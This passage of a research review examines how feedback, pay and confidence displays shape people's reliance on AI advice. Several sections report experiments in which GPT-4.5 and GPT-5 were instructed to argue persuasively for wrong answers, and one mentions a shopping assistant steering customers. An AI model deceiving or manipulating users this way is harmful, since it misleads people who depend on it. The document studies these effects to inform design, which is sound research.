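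The same error also changes how the person interprets other confidence levels. At a stated confidence of 10%, *v* rises from 0.29 to 0.43, because the person now thinks the AI's confidence is a weaker guide to its accuracy, whether that confidence is high or low.

If the AI had been right, *v* would have risen only from 0.89 to 0.90. A failure lowers trust about twelve times as much as a success raises it, even though the learning rate is the same, because the person already expected a success. High expectations alone may therefore explain some of the sharp loss of trust in the earlier experiments.

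The overconfident AI made most of its errors at stated confidences between 30% and 70%, and people learned to discount those figures. Errors at 90% were common only with the reversed AI, so people were right to keep trusting the overconfident AI's high figures. Their baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while their sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9. With those values, a stated confidence of 50% implies about a 13% chance that the AI is right, compared with 65% at the start. A stated 90% implies about 99%, which is more trust than people began with.

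The model predicted 75% of people's individual judgements, compared with 50% for guessing, so it describes the overall pattern better than it predicts any one decision. Li and Steyvers also conclude that people learn most from the most informative outcomes. In the overconfident condition, the fitted learning rate for sensitivity was 0.55 after right answers and 0.05 after wrong ones. The task's design may explain part of that gap. The overconfident AI's wrong answers clustered around a stated confidence of 50%, where the log-odds are zero, so they carried little information about sensitivity.

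### A belief that feedback must overturn

The reversed AI was more likely to be right when it stated low confidence. People did worse than chance at first, as one would expect if they took its stated confidence at face value. Their average accuracy then rose to 69%, but 44% of them were non-learners, whom Li and Steyvers defined as people who judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. With each of the other AIs, less than 15% were non-learners. The threshold is rough, since someone guessing throughout would have a 13% chance of exceeding it.

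With an overconfident AI, people can keep their original belief that the AI is more likely to be right when it is more confident, and feedback only has to teach them how confident it must be before they trust it. With the reversed AI, that belief is false. In the data/frame model, people adjust a frame to learn about the overconfident AI but must replace it to learn about the reversed one. Similarly, research on how people learn relationships between quantities has found that they learn increasing relationships faster than decreasing ones.

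The non-learners' average sensitivity to the AI's confidence fell to 0.01, so as a group they had dropped their original belief and come to treat that confidence as meaningless. Those who learned reached −2.15. Feedback seems to have convinced many people that their old rule was wrong without leading them to the opposite rule, which would have worked well.

Learners also changed their sensitivity much faster. Their fitted learning rate was 0.50 after the AI's wrong answers, compared with 0.015 for non-learners, and 0.14 after right answers, compared with 0.04. These rates mostly describe the difference between the groups rather than explain it, because the researchers had sorted people by how well they did. But they suggest that some non-learners needed more time. At these rates, and with the typical confidence figures in the table, a learner would take three or four trials to bring sensitivity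 from 0.69 to zero, while a non-learner would take about 50, the length of the experiment.

It would be unusual for an AI to be confident whenever it is wrong and unsure whenever it is right, but users can hold other mistaken beliefs, such as assuming that an AI has difficulty with the same photographs as people do. Telling these users how often the AI fails would lower their trust without correcting that assumption.

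### Why the dot task was easy to learn from

Unlike the students who looked for soldiers, participants had no answer of their own to defend and no evidence about the dots to weigh against the AI's confidence. A chatbot that argues for its answer also gives people much more to weigh than a single number does.

The feedback was also unusually good. It was immediate and always correct, and it covered the answers people had rejected as well as those they had accepted. The AI made about 25 errors in 50 trials, whereas one that was right 95% of the time would have made two or three, leaving people very little to learn from. The confidence figures also separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, which is rare in real systems.

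People may learn nothing without feedback. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI recommended "Over 21" or "Under 21" and participants received no explicit feedback. On average, their use of the recommendations showed no learning over time.

When feedback comes late, people can blame the wrong decision for a bad result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisors, one for attack and one for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score at the end. After a bad game, those who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, although the timing of their defence mattered more to the score. The study was small and had no comparison group with immediate feedback. A running score was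 visible during play, so the feedback was not entirely delayed. Still, the study illustrates why it is hard to learn from a final score, which reflects about seven decisions and the advice of two advisors.

People may also need to practise using an advisor's confidence figures. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, showed 60 people two advisors, supposedly other participants, who answered 120 questions and stated their confidence each time. Participants saw the correct answer after each question. They then chose between the advisors whenever the two disagreed, without feedback. In one pairing, the advisors were equally accurate but one was underconfident by about 15 points, so that advisor's 65% deserved as much weight as the other's 80%. Participants did not correct for this and, if anything, slightly favoured the other advisor. When the advisors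 differed in accuracy instead, participants did learn which one was right more often and gave that advisor about the right amount of extra weight.

### Feedback that lowered trust in good advice

Feedback had a less useful effect in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which reports two experiments with 252 people. Participants looked at photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco and named the city, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Everyone did ten practice tasks and then 30 more without feedback.

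In the first experiment, people got no feedback on the practice tasks either, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. In the second, the experimenters described the AI's confidence as too low, accurate or too high before practice. They also told people after each practice task whether their final answer was right, and at the end how accurate they and the AI had been. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, which is less impressive given that the experimenters had told them about it outright.

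With this support, people switched to the overconfident AI's wrong answers on 32% of the tasks where it was wrong, compared with 41% without it. But they also switched to its right answers less often, on 20% of the tasks where it was right, compared with 27%. (The rates for right answers are lower because people had more often chosen those answers already.) Both kinds of switching fell by about a quarter, as one would expect if people had come to trust the AI less without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Using the AI improved accuracy by 8.0 percentage points with support and 7.2 without, a difference that was not significant.

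People's trust in the AI's predictions also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although its accuracy was the same in both experiments. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an overconfident AI as they would an arrogant colleague. When the AI's confidence was accurate, the same support did not significantly change trust or behaviour. The loss of trust therefore seems to have come from learning that the AI was overconfident, not from the feedback itself.

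The results probably differed from those of the dot experiment in large part because there was less to learn. Li and colleagues kept the overconfident AI's stated confidence between 75% and 85% during practice, so people could hardly learn from ten rounds of feedback what a higher or lower figure meant. In the later tasks, the figures ranged from 65% to 95%, but the AI's accuracy varied only from 60% on the hardest set of photographs to 80% on the easiest. Even someone who corrected every figure perfectly would have had little idea which answers were wrong, whereas people in the dot experiment could identify nearly all the wrong answers from the figures.

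The two experiments also cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of the warning, because no group received only one of them. This matters because the warning gave people a reason to doubt the AI before they had seen any of its answers.

### Taking stated confidence at face value

A study of logic puzzles gives an idea of how much misleading confidence can harm people who have had no chance to learn that it is misleading. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, asked 184 people to solve 20 puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone had solved only about 26%, so most participants had little to rely on besides the advice and its label.

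Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. Accuracy rose by only 2 points on the seven puzzles where the label was misleading. People tended to accept wrong advice labelled as high confidence and to reject right advice labelled as low confidence.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers sorted the puzzles. If every label is accurate in hindsight, anyone who pays attention to the labels will do well. But a calibrated AI that states 80% confidence will still be wrong one time in five, and the researchers would have counted each of those errors as miscalibrated. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

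Participants rated the advice slightly more useful when the label matched (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues take this as a sign that people sensed the mismatches, but if they did, it helped them little. The label itself affected the ratings much more, with high-confidence advice scoring 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87.

### Telling people where an AI is weak

Designers can describe an AI's weaknesses case by case instead of leaving people to discover them. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) with 272 people, who predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and working hours. The AI was right 80% of the time. Everyone did ten practice cases and 40 paid ones, and learned after each whether their decision was correct.

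One group had no help from the AI. The others saw its prediction, either alone or with one of three additions: a statement that the AI was 80% accurate, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. For the last of these, the researchers trained a second model to find the kinds of people the AI was often wrong about.

| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
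| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI, and only they scored above the 80% that anyone could have reached by always following the advice. The gains were small, about one extra correct decision in 40, but they came from choosing better which advice to follow. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, both groups had about twice the odds of following correct advice, with no significant change in how often they followed wrong advice overall. By contrast, the separate verdicts in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues led people to follow more correct advice and more wrong advice.

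The average for wrong advice combines two opposite effects. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the cases so that the extra information was a useful warning for half of the AI's errors and falsely reassuring for the other half. When the AI was wrong and its stated confidence was low, people who saw that confidence had about 40% lower odds of following it than people who saw only the prediction. When it was wrong and its confidence was high, their odds were 2.8 times as high. Information about similar people had much the same effects, lowering the odds by about 45% in the first case and multiplying them by 1.9 in the second. The group shown confidence and the group shown similar people did not differ significantly, and neither reported understanding the AI better than people who had seen only its predictions.

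Feedback after every decision did not prevent people from following these confident errors, and it is hard to see how it could have. There were only four among the 40 paid cases, and people could not use the stated confidence to distinguish them from the many more cases in which the AI was confident and right. People who trusted the high figures were following a sensible rule. To catch the exceptions, they would have needed to notice a detail of the case that the AI had misjudged.

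## Chatbots that are always wrong

The AI systems in the previous section came with a number or two to help people judge each answer. A chatbot can also give reasons, respond to objections and flatter the user, which may make a wrong answer harder to recognise. Jones and colleagues tested in four experiments whether people learn to discount a chatbot that argues for wrong answers. Participants learned when they saw the correct answer after each conversation, but hardly at all when they didn't.

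### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The researchers chose questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts that people often get wrong. For example, participants had to say which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that is speeding up (forwards). They got about 49% of the questions right, no better than guessing.

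Each person then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The advisor was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, with instructions that specified which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew that the study involved some deception and that the advisor might sometimes be wrong, but not that it had been assigned a side. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

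The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure the effect of this record. In every group, the advisor argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers measured the share of people who switched to the advisor's answer, which they call "persuader success". In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%, and the advisor was right about half the time. Someone that unsure might well give a different answer if simply asked again. The researchers estimated that a person with confidence *c* would switch by chance at a rate of (1 − *c*)/2, or about 40% here.

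The table shows persuader success in the fifth conversation for all four experiments. The columns describe the advisor's record in the first four.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
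| 3: bare hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### What feedback changed

The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after every conversation. A chatbot that had been wrong all four times persuaded far fewer of them than one that had always been right, but it still persuaded 61%, well above the 40% expected by chance. The 128 students in the second experiment received no feedback, and the chatbot's record did not affect how often it persuaded them.

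The researchers had run these two experiments at different times, so the students might have differed in other ways. In the third experiment, with 420 students, they assigned feedback at random. They also made persuasion harder by using, as the fifth question, the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, a good record again made the chatbot much more persuasive. The always-wrong chatbot persuaded 21% of students, which was not clearly above the 3% expected by chance. Without feedback, it persuaded slightly more students than the always-right chatbot, but the difference was not significant.

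About half the students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a hint, a message from "the LLM Assistant" that named one answer as correct. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, 17% compared with 42% overall, but feedback had a similar effect on both. With feedback, a good record multiplied the odds of persuasion by about five for hints and nearly eight for conversations, a difference that was not significant. People may therefore have learned only whether the source's answers tended to be right, without developing any personal trust in the chatbot by talking to it. Changes in confidence suggested that the record mattered more in conversations, but that result was barely significant.

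The feedback in these experiments was unusually easy to learn from. In the first four conversations, the chatbot disagreed with each student twice. Students then learned that they had been wrong both times if their chatbot was always right, or right both times if it was always wrong. The chatbot disagreed with them again in the fifth conversation, so they could apply the same lesson.

Feedback showing that a chatbot was reliable could also mislead students. In the third experiment, 67% of students who had seen the chatbot proved right gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those who had talked to an equally reliable chatbot without feedback. The first group had sensibly learned to trust the chatbot, but the researchers then gave them a case where it was wrong.

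### Whether trust is earned

Most people followed the chatbot from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it proved reliable. In the first experiment, the chatbot's rate of persuading students who disagreed with it rose from 80% to 95% over the first four conversations if it was always right. The rate fell from 77% to 54% if it was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. The second experiment found no such trends when students received no feedback. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and that people lose it but do not gain it. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found a similar asymmetry with human advisors, whose reputations formed quickly and seemed easier to lose than to gain.

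High expectations alone can produce this asymmetry, as they do in the learning model that Li and Steyvers fitted to the dot task. Suppose someone trusts a chatbot as much as if they had seen it answer nine out of ten questions correctly. Four more right answers would raise their estimate of its accuracy from 90% to 93% (13 in 14), while four wrong ones would lower it to 64% (9 in 14). A person who is close to guessing should still follow an advisor they think is right 64% of the time. Many of the 61% who followed the always-wrong chatbot may have reasoned this way, especially if they had used good chatbots before.

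However, the conclusion that people do not gain trust is too strong. In the first two experiments, people followed the chatbot so often that their trust had little room to grow. It had more room in the third, where persuasion by an always-right chatbot was 38% without feedback and 67% with it. With 39 to 61 people in each group, chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

The fourth experiment tested the question directly. Persuasion rose from 83% in both groups' first conversations to 90% in the last conversation with an always-right chatbot, but the increase was not significant. However, advisors defended the right answer in about 80% of those first conversations and only about half of the last ones, which made persuasion harder in the last ones. Compared with the half-right group's first conversations alone, persuasion rose from 74% to 90%, which was barely significant. People can apparently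 gain trust in a chatbot when they start with doubts and receive proof that it is right.

### Mistakes or deception

At the end of each experiment, participants rated two explanations for the advisor's wrong answers on a scale from 1 to 7. One was that it "made errors or had incorrect information", and the other was that somebody had intentionally instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer. In the first experiment, students with the always-wrong chatbot rated error at 5.7 and deliberate instruction at 5.9, while students with the half-right chatbot rated both at 4.9. Deliberate instruction was the true explanation, since the model could answer the questions correctly when asked to. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice.

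A milder reading is possible, because a rating of 5.9 out of 7 is a strong suspicion, and it was correct. Both explanations can also be true, so someone sure of the deception might still have thought the chatbot had made mistakes. Asking people to choose between the explanations would have been a better test. Still, the students had some evidence they could have used, since an advisor guessing between two answers will be wrong four times in a row only once in 16 attempts. Ignorance could explain a longer run of errors if the advisor shared common misconceptions, which these questions invited.

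Without feedback, people understood even less of what was happening. Students in the second experiment thought the always-wrong chatbot was less likely to have made errors than the half-right one (4.1 against 4.9), and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they suspected deception.

Confusing mistakes with deliberate deception matters because they call for different precautions. If a chatbot makes honest mistakes, its user can reasonably keep trusting it with easier questions. If somebody has set it up to mislead, it may give accurate answers when the user can check them and wrong ones when they can't. Jones and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that steers customers towards particular products. A customer who thought its bad recommendations were mistakes might not be cautious enough about the next one.

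### Noticing errors without trusting less

Students who received no feedback were only slightly aware that a chatbot had been wrong, and this awareness had no visible effect on what they did in the final conversation. In the second experiment, they rated how often the chatbot had said incorrect things at 3.0 out of 7 if it had always been right, and at 4.0 in the other two groups. With feedback, the corresponding ratings were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. Without feedback, the chatbot was almost equally persuasive in all three groups. In the third experiment, students without feedback found the always-wrong chatbot less persuasive and more deceptive than the always-right one, but did not reliably report more errors.

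Even with feedback, students' ratings of the chatbot did not match their behaviour. Students in the first experiment gave the always-wrong chatbot only 2.5 out of 7 when asked how likely they would be to follow its recommendations in a real situation, although most of them had just followed one.

The slight awareness probably came from the first four conversations, which were about questions that students had answered very confidently. In the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with students who received no feedback, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. The chatbot's arguments seem to have let these students be fairly selective, because students who saw only hints followed 25% of the right hints and 32% of the wrong ones.

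The students could often recognise a bad argument on a subject they felt sure about, but did not become more sceptical of the chatbot that had made it. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. In terms of the data/frame model, they questioned individual pieces of advice but kept the frame that the advisor was helpful.

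This selectivity disappeared when people were unsure. In the final conversations of the first experiment, the chatbot persuaded 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, and the students' accuracy fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it. Across all four experiments, among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, the chatbot was only about one percentage point more likely to persuade them when it argued for the truth. Among those who were 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points. Few people consult a chatbot about things they are 90% sure of. Even when participants were at least 90% confident, 45% of their own answers were wrong.

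In the first experiment, feedback changed how much people relied on the chatbot, but there is no sign that it made them better overall at telling right arguments from wrong ones. Two of the three groups had no chance to learn this, because one group's chatbot had always been right and the other's had always been wrong. The third group's chatbot had been right half the time, and the results imply that about 87% of this group followed the advice in the final conversation when it was right, compared with 71% when it was wrong. A mixed record may encourage people to consider each argument on its merits, but the group had only 44 members.

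In all the experiments, participants who had studied physics, logic or probability answered more questions on those subjects correctly on their own, but they were no harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants who liked effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

### Human advisors

In the fourth experiment, some participants took the role of the advisor. The researchers recruited adults in the United States online, and 263 of them made the decisions. The researchers also replaced GPT-4.5 with the newer GPT-5. All 263 decision-makers received feedback, and their advisor had been right either every time or half the time.

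The chatbot persuaded more people than the human advisors did, and only the chatbot clearly benefited from a good record. This is only weak evidence that people trust machines more than other people, because the researchers did not tell participants whether their advisor was a human or a machine. Nearly everyone who talked to the chatbot recognised it as one. Those who talked to a human were about evenly split on whether it was a human or a machine, and their belief made no significant difference to whether the advisor persuaded them.

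The quality of the arguments is a better explanation. The human advisors had no special knowledge of the questions and had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the chatbot. Even when they defended the right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5% of the chatbot's. One wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". People may give an advisor little credit for a right answer supported by bad arguments. As in many earlier comparisons of machines and people, the human was an amateur, and an expert might have done much better.

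In the final conversations, the amateurs persuaded 65% of people when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, while the chatbot persuaded 78% and 63%. People were about twice as likely to follow a human's advice when it was right as when it was wrong, but only 1.2 times as likely with the chatbot. The experiment was too small to establish that these gaps really differ. If they do, it may be harder for people to follow a more skilful advisor only when it is right, because it can make a good case for either answer.

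### Agreement as a substitute for truth

Jones and colleagues had expected people to learn something without feedback, because earlier studies had found that they could. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the years of historical events, with advisors who offered an estimate and a range. Such advice contains clues to its quality. Somebody who can't date the US constitution still knows that 1450 is far too early, and can see that an advisor who offers a range of 900 years doesn't know the date. A question with two plausible answers provides fewer such clues, and a chatbot can explain away an answer that looks odd.

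Agreement is a clue of a more general kind. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people without feedback judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them, and give most weight to the cases where they feel sure. If a person is right at rate *a*, an advisor is right at rate *b*, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a two-option question at the rate

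*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Someone who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 63% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. On questions where the same person is right 95% of the time, they will agree with the two advisors 77% and 59% of the time. The gap between the advisors doubles, so people can learn an advisor's accuracy faster from the answers they are sure of, provided that their confidence is a good guide to their own accuracy.

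Pescetelli and Yeung tested this by briefly showing people two boxes of dots and asking which contained more. Participants answered, heard from one of four computer-generated advisors, and could then change their answer. In the first experiment, with 46 people, advisors were right 80% or 60% of the time. After many encounters with each advisor, the more accurate ones had more influence, even among people who received no feedback. Those people also rated the more accurate advisors as more competent, but the difference was not significant.

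The second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. People without feedback rated advisors as more competent when the advisors agreed with them more often. Accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings, but it had a small effect on how much the advice influenced people. Agreement also increased trust among people who received feedback, although it added no information about the advisor's accuracy.

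A third experiment compared three advisors who were equally accurate and agreed with people equally often overall. Without feedback, an advisor who tended to agree when people were sure influenced them more than one whose agreement did not depend on their confidence. With feedback, people rated the first of these lowest of the three, which was sensible because an advisor who agrees mainly when they are already sure is of little use to them.

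People also use agreement to choose their advisors. In nine experiments with 360 people in total, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024, *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*) let participants get to know two advisors and then pick which one to hear from. When one advisor was more accurate and the other agreed with the participant more, people who had received feedback overwhelmingly picked the accurate one. Without feedback, some people preferred accuracy and others preferred agreement.

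In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their date again. Most people felt sure of their answers in the first 20 cases, though they were often wrong. A machine-learning model agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. Nobody received feedback. On the next ten cases, people relied more on the model if it had agreed with them more often.

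In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on 50% or 80% of them. This figure largely determined how much people relied on the model afterwards, and agreement with the model no longer had a clear effect. A single overall score can therefore replace a misleading clue, and it is much easier to provide than the correct answer to every question. Lu and Yin point out that it may also lead people to ignore useful information in the pattern of agreement. Without a score, people risk relying too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them.

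The chatbot experiments removed agreement as a clue to accuracy. The first four conversations covered two questions the participant had confidently answered correctly and two they had confidently answered incorrectly. The always-right chatbot agreed with the correct answers and disagreed with the incorrect ones, while the always-wrong chatbot did the reverse, so both agreed equally often. Only the quality of a chatbot's arguments could show whether it was right, and that was not enough to change how much participants relied on it later.

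In everyday use, people might well notice that a chatbot was always wrong, because it would often contradict answers they were confident about. If 90% of those answers were right, it would contradict nine out of ten of them. On questions as misleading as the ones in these experiments, where only 55% of the most confident answers were right, it would contradict just over half. Agreement is therefore least informative on subjects where people have confident misconceptions. It is also a poor guide when a chatbot tends to agree with its users, because they will find it trustworthy whether or not its advice is good.

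### Real chatbots

The chatbots in the experiments were wrong every time, which no ordinary chatbot is, so feedback was more effective than it would usually be. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, 81% of people will see no error in their first four conversations. Feedback would then confirm their trust, and they could easily follow the chatbot's first serious mistake. Participants also got an authoritative correct answer immediately, whereas someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a diet or a career may wait years for a result that has many other causes.

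The chatbot's instructions to win people over, build rapport and never change sides probably also made it more persuasive than most. It still changed sides in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer. One question asked when a jar was half full if the sourdough starter in it doubled in size every day and filled the jar on day 10. The chatbot gave up in 54% of the conversations where it had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9. The "always wrong" advisor was therefore not quite always wrong, and the figures slightly understate how persuasive it was when it followed its instructions.

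The finding that people do not learn without feedback comes entirely from undergraduates at one American university. In the fourth experiment, a chatbot's record also mattered to adults of various ages, but all of them received feedback. Each experiment used a single model, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, so newer models may be harder to catch when instructed to mislead.

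The five conversations took place in one session, and in the first experiment they averaged little more than a minute each. People who use a chatbot for months have many more chances to catch it contradicting itself or something they know, but they also have more time to get used to accepting its answers. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, so some may have found it easier to accept a fluent argument than to work out what was wrong with it.

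## Reasoning puzzles with pay and feedback

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to check a chatbot's advice, and telling them whether they were right gives them some evidence of how good that advice is. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did both at once. People overrode wrong advice twice as often, but they also became much better at solving the puzzles alone, so it is hard to tell what they learned about the chatbot.

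### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct prices are 5 cents for the ball and $1.05 for the bat. The algebra is easy, but people have to doubt their first answer before they will bother with it. Shaw and Nave reworded the problems because many people know the originals.

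Each puzzle came with a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which people could choose to consult. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they did, they followed 93% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. They were also more confident than people without the chatbot, by about 12 points out of 100.

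Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning. Nave's example of offloading, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), is using a calculator. They also describe surrender as a habit of dependence, which is broader than the particular errors they call automation bias.

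The experiments recorded people's answers but not how they reached them. Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer. Across their experiments, this happened in 73% of the cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Some may have thought hard and found the explanation convincing. Others would have given the same answer anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one. The 14-point fall in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 80% follow rate.

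### Paying people and marking their answers

The third experiment recruited 450 participants online. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. The others received no feedback and no pay for correct answers. Everyone solved one puzzle without the chatbot, at a random point, and could use it for the other six.

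| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice overridden, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People were more selective when they had the bonus and feedback. They followed right advice at 1.6 times the rate they followed wrong advice, compared with 1.1 times without the bonus and feedback. A general loss of trust in the chatbot cannot explain this, because it would have made people follow less of the right advice too.

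Even with the bonus and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved far fewer puzzles when it was wrong (40.6%) than when it was right (84.8%). This 44-point gap was not significantly smaller than the 50-point gap among people who consulted it at least twice without the bonus and feedback. Even careful people would likely show some gap, because someone who can't solve a puzzle may have nothing better to go on than a chatbot that is right half the time.

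### More effort or a better mental model

People may have improved because they corrected their mental model of the chatbot after seeing it fail, or because they worked harder. Someone who solves a puzzle will accept the right answer and reject the wrong one, whatever they think of the chatbot. Overrides of wrong advice rose by 22 points, and so did accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot.

The other figures in the table also suggest that the bonus and feedback raised accuracy through effort. Without them, wrong advice from the chatbot reduced accuracy from 42.4% to 30.7%, a loss of 28% of the answers that people would otherwise have got right. With them, it reduced accuracy from 64.2% to 45.5%, a loss of 29%. Right advice corrected 45% of the answers that people would otherwise have got wrong in one group, and 47% in the other. The chatbot seems to have influenced both groups about equally,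 and the group with the bonus and feedback seems to have done better because it could solve more of the puzzles unaided. This comparison is rough because each person attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot, so it could miss a moderate change in the chatbot's influence.

Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle to make thinking harder. In the pooled analysis of their experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points whether the chatbot was right, wrong or absent. Time pressure, too, changed people's own performance but left the chatbot's influence much the same.

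Shaw and Nave argue that if people followed the chatbot because they thought it was accurate, feedback should have made them defer to it less. But people had little chance to learn how accurate it was. It was wrong on about three of the six puzzles, and people who did not always consult it missed some of these errors. The feedback also covered only whether the person's own answer was right, so someone who overrode the chatbot and was wrong could not tell whether the chatbot had been right. By the same calculation as for the always-wrong chatbots, someone who first expected 90% accuracy would still expect 75% after three right answers and three wrong ones.

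Money can also reduce reliance on bad advice without any feedback. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. People could decline to answer, but access to the AI made them much less willing to do so. In the first of five experiments, they declined 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it.

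In three of the experiments, some people earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly.

| Experiment | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | With AI, unpaid | With AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: advice on request | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3: advice on request, reminders of the stakes | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
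| Study 4: advice always shown, reminders of the stakes | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

In the last two experiments, payment helped people who had the AI but not people without it, so the improvement cannot have come from remembering the films better. The people with the AI also received no feedback to show that the advice was bad. They seem to have become less willing to accept an answer they could not check. When advice came only on request, paid participants also asked for it less often, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

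This suggests that the bonus alone could have caused some of the extra overrides in Shaw and Nave's experiment. The comparison is imperfect, because their participants lost nothing by answering wrongly, and effort helps more with solving a logic puzzle than with recalling a forgotten uniform.

To separate the causes, an experiment would need four groups: one with pay, one with feedback, one with both and one with neither. Everyone should also solve several puzzles without the chatbot and estimate how often it is right, both before and after the experiment. If effort is the cause, pay should increase overrides from the first puzzle, before anyone has received feedback, and people should also solve more puzzles correctly without the chatbot. If people are correcting their beliefs, feedback should increase overrides gradually, and their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy should get closer to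 its actual accuracy.

Two additions would make the test stronger. The researchers could make the chatbot right 50% of the time for some people and 90% for others. Reliance should come to differ between the two groups only if people are learning about the chatbot. They could also end with a set of puzzles without pay or feedback, since a corrected belief should persist better than extra effort once these are removed. Feedback without pay changed how much people relied on the always-wrong chatbots, so such learning is possible, but Shaw and Nave's experiment cannot show how much of it took place.

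### Making people think first

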